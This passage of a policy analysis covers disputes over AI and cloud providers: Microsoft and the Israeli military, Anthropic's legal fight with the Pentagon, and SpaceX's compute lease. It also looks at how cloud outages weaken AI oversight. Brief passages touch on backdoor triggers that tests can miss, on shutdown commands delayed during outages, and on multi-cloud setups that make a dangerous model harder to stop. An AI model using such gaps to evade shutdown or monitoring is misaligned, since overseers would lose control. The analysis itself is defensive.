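The cutoff was narrow, since Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military and went on protecting Israel's computer systems. It was also late, coming seven weeks after the Guardian's first story. According to the newspaper's sources, the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of that story and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. A dedicated 100-gigabit line can carry that much in about a week. Microsoft could have frozen the account on the first day, but only by relying on a newspaper report to act against a customer it had cleared in May.

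Amazon may also be a more dependable host for the unit. In October 2025 the Guardian reported that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Amazon and Google bars them from suspending the government's service, even if it breaches their usual terms. A large enough customer can get a supplier's conditions removed before it signs.

The people on the recordings had no contract with Microsoft and no decision they could appeal. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained on their behalf to Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Microsoft in the EU.

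### Anthropic's two bans

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had its own version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. It could use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026).

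Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A monitoring program scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, so it would learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked the software contractor Palantir about the part Anthropic's technology had played in the operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The question still did lasting damage, because officials said it made them doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working in a war.

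The Pentagon had been asking since autumn 2025 for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with information about Americans.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the bans. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the second implies that the government can't do without a model that the first treats as too dangerous to keep.

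Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main cloud providers, both sell to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's post meant that Anthropic would have lost its data centres as well as its defence contracts.

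The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower and dealt with the Pentagon's own systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary, had called Anthropic a "hostile party" in a memorandum on 2 March. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote "we are very close here".

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

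| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| By doing what | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

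By the time Judge Lin ruled on the first designation, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into installed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and misapplied the statute. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic lost only one substantial claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

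The D.C. Circuit let the second designation stand in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Neomi Rao. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, with no bad motive required for either. Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks fits both definitions.

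Anthropic's lack of a kill switch made no difference to the majority, because the Pentagon will need newer versions of any model and Anthropic decides in training how each one behaves. The judges excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since put its case to Hegseth and lost. They also found that he had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term rather than for its opinions.

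Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because the words around it in the law describe sabotage and malice. She wrote that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She added that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and receiving a designation.

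The majority's one good textual argument is that Congress wrote "an adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, which suggests that it wanted the newer one to reach further. But that wording only settles who can pose a risk, and Henderson has the better reading of what they must do. Under the majority's definitions, a company that licenses software for 500 users and blocks the 501st has arguably manipulated its product to deny a function. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, worries about the ruling's effect on ordinary licence terms.

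On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it complains that an American company received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

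The second designation still stands. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it during the case, describing the harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company. Anthropic estimates its lost business at billions of dollars, Reuters reported. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), but its contractors can use Claude for other customers.

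### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Katsas took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. A satellite company can cut a drone's link during an operation, but Anthropic could not shut down an installed copy of Claude, because the copy runs on servers Anthropic cannot reach and does not change by itself.

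Anthropic exerts its influence before deployment, when it trains the next version of its model. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before using it, and if they dislike the result they can keep the old one for a while. These tests can miss hidden behavior, since Anthropic's researchers showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to behave well until it meets a particular trigger. But OpenAI or Google could hide a trigger just as easily. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a reason to test every supplier's models, but a weak reason to expel the supplier that openly announced its limits.

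One of the Pentagon's complaints deserves more sympathy. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either ban. If that account is right, an officer facing an incoming attack might have had to reach an executive in San Francisco first. A contract should settle such exceptions in advance.

The Pentagon has since removed much of this risk by other means. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the June presidential memorandum that stopped vendors from disabling deployed military models also forbids them to degrade or modify those models without government approval.

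Replacing Claude took longer than Hegseth's remarks about other vendors implied. The Pentagon's deadline for removing it fell at the start of September. That month the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved elsewhere and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The difficulty of replacing Claude quickly gave Anthropic little leverage, because the company could not withdraw the copies already in use and Amodei had offered to help with the handover. The government had much more leverage, because it could take away Anthropic's military customers at once, and it tried to take away the company's suppliers too.

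### SpaceX as Anthropic's landlord

Anthropic was short of computing power in spring 2026, and SpaceX had more than it could use. On 6 May SpaceX announced that it would lease Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee, which has roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk had built it to train Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude. He had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, but now wrote that nobody there had set off his "evil detector" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

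In another post, Musk claimed that SpaceX had the right to "reclaim the compute" if Claude ever acted in ways that "harm humanity". The press release did not mention this condition, and Roytburg could not establish whether the contract included it. Before its stock-market listing, SpaceX later told investors that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. That is $15 billion a year, several times the $3 billion to $4 billion that one analyst had first estimated.

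SpaceX can already give notice and take the chips back within three months for any reason, including a better offer. Musk's harm condition would add something only if it let SpaceX act immediately, and nothing public shows that it does.

Anthropic could not replace the site within ninety days by building another, since even the first version of Colossus took about a month longer than that to build. It would have to find spare capacity in existing data centres, at a time when chips are scarce. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead.

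Anthropic would survive the loss because it also rents from Amazon and Google. It announced the lease together with higher usage limits for customers, so losing Colossus would probably mean lower limits and slower research. The loss would still be substantial, since 220,000 chips working together could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 13 days at the speed assumed earlier. The rent is $15 billion a year, more than a third of the roughly $40 billion in yearly revenue that Anthropic was on track for in May.

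### Why a rival makes a poor judge

If Claude did something terrible, SpaceX would have to decide whether it counted as harm to humanity. SpaceX has a conflict of interest in that decision, because Grok benefits whenever Anthropic is without chips. The phrase "harm humanity" is also vague enough to cover almost anything, from helping to design a virus to putting accountants out of work, so a court could not easily find that SpaceX had misapplied it.

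SpaceX also has a reason to overlook real harm. It would forgo $1.25 billion for each month that the chips stood idle, which could persuade it to wait for more evidence. The two motives conflict, and an outsider could not tell which had prevailed. Gene Munster, an investor, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and told Roytburg that the main uncertainty was Musk, who "can change his mind".

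SpaceX would also have little evidence to act on. It could measure how heavily its chips are used, but Anthropic has every reason to keep its models and its customers' conversations hidden from a competitor. Evidence of harm would most likely come from the news, as it did for Microsoft.

Musk also has not said that the condition applies to Grok. In January 2026 regulators in several countries investigated Grok after users used it to make sexualised pictures of real people, but SpaceX's AI business kept its chips. SpaceX would be much easier to believe if it published one standard and applied it to both its customers and itself.

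### One owner for satellites, chips and models

SpaceX owns satellites, data centres and Grok, so it can sell a customer a drone's communications link, the model that analyses its video and the servers that run the model. Each service might have an alternative, but replacing all three at once is far harder. The customer can also lose all three services together if SpaceX's management decides, on its own or under government pressure, to stop serving it.

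A supplier can threaten to withdraw an important service over an unrelated dispute. In June 2025, during an argument with President Trump about a tax and spending bill, Musk said that SpaceX would start decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the space station. He took back the threat within hours.

The Pentagon buys launches and satellite links from SpaceX, and in February 2026 Axios reported that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, had agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes. SpaceX therefore stood to gain military business when Hegseth expelled Anthropic, and three months later it began collecting rent from Anthropic. An official who wants to investigate Grok has to consider what else the government needs from SpaceX.

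The satellite and cloud layers may merge further. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. Inspectors can visit a building in Tennessee to count its chips, but they would have to rely on SpaceX's own figures for chips in orbit.

Common ownership could make oversight simpler, because a regulator with authority over SpaceX could cover the link, the servers and the model with a single order. Such oversight would work only if SpaceX kept reliable records of its own decisions and handed them over. The contradictory accounts of who slowed Ukraine's satellite service in October 2026 give reason to doubt that it would.

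### A gap in the law or unelected executives?

American and European rules both leave gaps in how they limit military and surveillance uses of AI. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban any type of them, and Hegseth or a successor can rewrite it. American agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it practical to combine such records for millions of people. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on.

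Suppliers also know things that legislators do not. A crane's manufacturer states the load at which the crane may tip over, and doing so is not taking control of the building site. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons rests largely on this kind of knowledge, because it depends on how often Claude makes mistakes. His case against mass surveillance rests on it only partly. Claude might collect more than its user intended, but if it did the job very well, the objection would rest on a view of what the law should be, on which Anthropic's engineers have no special authority.

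Hegseth answered that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He is right that the public does not elect the people who control Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of its directors. A separate company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This arrangement protects the two bans from shareholders who would prefer the Pentagon's money, but gives the public no say in them.

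The complaint about executives is weaker as an argument against the bans. Anthropic declined to sell two uses of a product; it did not order anyone to do anything. The Pentagon went to other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Hegseth's post. The complaint would be much stronger against a supplier that nobody could replace, or one that could stop its service in the middle of an operation. SpaceX comes closer to that description than Anthropic does.

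OpenAI's deal also shows the main weakness of private conditions, which is that a customer refused by one supplier can turn to another. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon were "safety theater". If the leading developers agreed to refuse the same uses, they would together control a chokepoint, but they might also face an antitrust case for a joint boycott.

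Suppliers' conditions are therefore a reasonable stopgap if they are specific, published before any dispute and the same for every customer, and if the supplier enforces them by ending a contract with notice. Anthropic's bans nearly meet this standard, although the company gave the Pentagon looser terms than its other customers. Microsoft's rule was published and fairly clear, but the company enforced it only after a newspaper detected a violation. Musk's condition meets almost none of these criteria.

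Congress could make the Pentagon bans unnecessary by writing its own limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Elected representatives would then make the decision, and every supplier would compete under the same rules. A statute could also let an inspector general with the right clearances read the prompts that Anthropic never sees, which would fix the problem that no contract has solved.

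## Outages and attacks on shared cloud and cable networks

Microsoft, Anthropic and SpaceX could each choose to withdraw a service, but customers also lose service without the provider choosing to cut them off. In the thirteen months from October 2025, software faults stopped large parts of Amazon's cloud, Cloudflare's network and Microsoft's office services for between three hours and a day each. Iranian drones permanently destroyed some customers' data in the Gulf. Such failures can also interrupt the tools people use to supervise AI, sometimes while the AI keeps running.

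### Three software failures

The Amazon outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. It affected most services in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls Amazon's most popular region. The trouble started with the address records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. One program writes lists of the servers that should receive DynamoDB's traffic, and three identical programs at separate sites publish them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of the publishers collided:

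1. One publisher checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran unusually slowly and did not check again.
2. Another publisher put out a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow publisher overwrote the new list with its own, by then badly out of date.
4. The faster publisher deleted that list as obsolete, which left DynamoDB with no address at all.

Engineers restored the records by hand in under three hours. The rest of the delay came mostly from backlogs. The system that manages Amazon's servers had so many servers to reconnect that its attempts timed out before they finished, and Amazon had no established procedure for this. Amazon ran three publishers so that losing one wouldn't matter, but the fault was in how they interacted.

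Cloudflare stands between many websites and their visitors, and filters out attacks and unwanted automated traffic. On 18 November 2025 it changed the permissions on a database, which made a routine query return duplicate rows. The results went into a file that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise bots. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed. At first only some versions of the file were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Many users couldn't reach services including ChatGPT and Claude. The main failure lasted from 11:20 to 14:30 UTC, and Cloudflare finished the last repairs at 17:06 (Cloudflare, 2025).

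Microsoft's outage a year later lasted far longer, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, though not every customer was affected throughout. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365, regained email after nearly 18 hours (Redmond 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*).

An update in July introduced a flaw that could overwhelm the servers directing traffic to Microsoft's email service. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the flaw is milder (Constantin 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). On 12 November three ordinary events coincided: some servers were out for maintenance, traffic from Teams moved onto the email gateways, and North American use peaked (Microsoft 2026). Each server that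 failed passed its traffic to a healthy one, which then failed too. Within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. Microsoft couldn't quickly reverse the update because it was months old.

The outage disabled Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for many customers. The connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to Microsoft 365 also had problems, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*.

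### Drones in the Gulf and a cut in the Red Sea

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded near a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre failures, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

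Amazon divides each region into availability zones, separate sites that are supposed to back each other up. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, so customers with copies in those two could still lose service. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports failures at several banks and at Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery service. Amazon told customers to restore their systems in other regions. Some hospitals, banks and government agencies couldn't legally do so because local rules required them to keep their data in the country.

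Amazon said in September that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The US military was running an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud when the war began, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

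Cutting a cable often does less harm, because the traffic can go another way. On 6 September 2025, several cables failed in the Red Sea near Jeddah, probably because a ship dragged its anchor across them. Microsoft rerouted Azure traffic that normally went through the Middle East and warned customers that it would be slower. The confirmed effect was delay, not loss of service. A detour of 10,000 km adds about a tenth of a second to a round trip through optical fibre. A chatbot user would hardly notice that delay, but it could matter to a drone pilot.

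### What supervisors lose in an outage

Amazon's and Cloudflare's accounts both describe failures in the kinds of tools that AI oversight relies on, but neither mentions an AI model that ran without its safety filters.

| Tool | Documented effect | Possible effect on AI oversight (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filters | Cloudflare's email filter lost a source of data and caught less spam, while email kept flowing | A chatbot that loses its filter has to stop answering or answer unfiltered |
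| Logs | Amazon needed until 28 October to fill in some call-centre data | Reviewers find misuse days after it happened |
| Identity checks | Cloudflare's Access service refused most new logins but left existing sessions open | An intruder stays logged in while the administrator who would remove them can't log in |
| Incident reports | Amazon's customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours | A warning about a dangerous model reaches nobody who can act on it |
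| Stop commands | Amazon's running servers carried on, but changes to their state could be delayed | A developer can't shut down a rented server through Amazon's controls |

The outage's most worrying effect was the delay to stop commands. Amazon's management system holds a lease on each physical server, which it renews every few minutes. During the outage these leases began to expire. Customers' programs kept running, but the system needed a new lease before it could complete a change such as a shutdown. In effect, the servers failed open, as some drones do when they lose their link. The system had re-established all the leases by 5:28 a.m., so a shutdown might have been delayed by more than five hours. A developer already connected to the server could probably still have ended the program directly.

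Identity checks can also fail unevenly. During the outage, Cloudflare's customers could not reliably change who had access, because changes failed or spread very slowly. Most also could not log in to the control panel, which would have made it harder to move their traffic elsewhere.

Microsoft's outage affected several security products at once, including Defender, which detects attacks, and Purview, which companies use to audit how employees and Copilot handle data. Ticong (2026) raised concerns in *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* about the delivery of critical security alerts, which may arrive after an attack is over if they are a day late.

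The Amazon outage also disabled the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, so a team that had chosen Signal as its backup to an Amazon-hosted system would have lost both. After the Gulf strikes, Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit its Emirati data centres. It confirmed the drone strikes nearly 36 hours after it first reported disruption, according to The Stack. Amazon promises to publish an account of every major outage and keep it available for at least five years (AWS). These accounts help engineers prevent later failures, but a regulator deciding whether to act during an outage needs information much sooner.

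### The arithmetic of backup

A supplier that is down 0.1% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If two such suppliers fail independently, both are down at once for 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's failures strike both together. The shared downtime is a tenth of 8.8 hours, or about 53 minutes, which is a hundred times as long. A third supplier with the same weakness would remove most of the 32 seconds but none of the 53 minutes. Halving the shared failures would save 26 minutes. What suppliers have in common therefore matters more than how many of them there are:

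- **Software.** In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, whichever cloud their owners used.
- **Power.** In October 2026 a fault in an underground power cable cut the main supply to one of Google's three London zones, and a misconfigured controller contributed to the failure. Google's services had problems for about six hours, which affected HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Royal Mail, as Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports.
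- **Login systems.** During the Virginia outage, some Amazon customers couldn't sign in to manage servers in other regions.
- **Jurisdiction.** Anthropic sold Fable 5 through three American clouds, and one letter from the Commerce Department led it to withdraw the model from all of them.

Switching to a backup also takes time. If a supplier fails four times a year and each switch takes 15 minutes, the customer loses an hour a year to switching alone. Yearly averages also hide rare, long failures. Microsoft's single outage was equal to almost three years of downtime at the expected rate of 0.1%.

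### What the remedies cost

Using a second supplier means storing another copy of the data, holding enough computing power in reserve, and employing engineers who understand both systems. For some companies this is worthwhile. New Relic puts the average cost of a serious outage at $1.85 million an hour, though it sells monitoring software and so has an interest in a high figure. At that rate, cutting annual downtime from 8.8 hours to 53 minutes would save about $14.6 million. Most small companies lose far less. A second supplier is harder for AI developers to use because a model tuned for Google's chips needs more work before it runs well on Nvidia's, and spare chips are scarce.

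Using a second supplier for AI monitoring can increase downtime. Suppose a developer runs its model on one cloud and its safety filter on another, and each is down 0.1% of the time. If the model stops whenever the filter fails, users lose service for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8. If the model keeps running, it runs unfiltered for almost nine hours a year. If both were on the same cloud, they would often fail together, so the model would run unfiltered for less time, but an intruder in that cloud could tamper with both. It is better to run a copy of the filter on each cloud and stop the model only if both copies fail.

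Developers can also design AI agents to stop without receiving a command. An agent could need a fresh permit every five minutes and halt when its permit expires. If its supervisors lost contact, the agent would stop within five minutes. But a failure of the permit service would halt every agent, including one in the middle of transferring a patient's records. The service would need a backup, and each agent would need a safe way to pause.

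Local fallback is cheaper when it covers only essential functions. A hospital could keep recent logs, an emergency switch and a list of telephone numbers on site, and work without AI for a day. Running a whole model locally would keep more services going, but it would require a local copy of the weights, which might be easier to steal and which the developer couldn't withdraw.

Suppliers can also stop one mistake from spreading everywhere. After another outage on 5 December 2025 affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes, Cloudflare began a repair plan called "Fail Small" (Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025)). It has since built a system that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if they cause trouble. This helps every customer without requiring anyone to buy a second service. Gradual release works less well against a flaw like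 Microsoft's, which was harmless for months after its release.

### Europe's sovereign clouds

European governments are trying to reduce their dependence on American clouds. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025, and European providers about 15%. Concern grew in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court.

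The EU's Data Act makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. Since September 2025, customers have been able to start switching with no more than two months' notice, and from 12 January 2027 providers may not charge them for switching. A customer that uses two clouds side by side may still have to pay what it costs to move data between them, so the law helps companies replace a provider more than it helps them keep a backup.

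Banks have stricter rules. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to plan how they would manage without an important technology supplier. In November 2025, European financial regulators also placed 19 suppliers under direct supervision, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

A sovereign cloud is supposed to keep data and control of the service within a country or the EU, but products differ widely. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own login system and staff who live in the EU. This should protect it from a failure in Virginia, but Amazon must still obey American law. S3NS belongs to the French defence company Thales and runs Google's cloud software. The US government has less direct power over it, though it could order Google to stop supplying updates. Both services share software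 with their American counterparts, so they may share its flaws. OVHcloud, a French company with its own data centres, is more independent but much smaller.

Public spending is small compared with the market. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender for sovereign cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years, roughly a thousandth of what customers worldwide spend on cloud infrastructure in a quarter. The Commission also wants to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity, but its target date is in the early 2030s.

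Keeping all data at home can also make a country more vulnerable, as the Emirates found. Estonia's sensible compromise is to keep copies of important government records in a data centre in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the site protections similar to an embassy's. A bomb in Tallinn would not destroy those copies, and Estonia keeps legal control of them.

Spreading AI across more suppliers and countries also makes it harder to shut down deliberately. A developer with working copies on American, French and German clouds could move its users within minutes of receiving one government's order to stop. A French cloud could ignore a letter like the one Commerce sent in June 2026. That would protect customers from a mistaken order but would also keep a dangerous model running. Regulators could limit this by agreeing in advance to pass each other urgent stop requests, while each decides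 under its own law whether to act. They would also need to know where the backup copies are, so developers should have to register them before an emergency.
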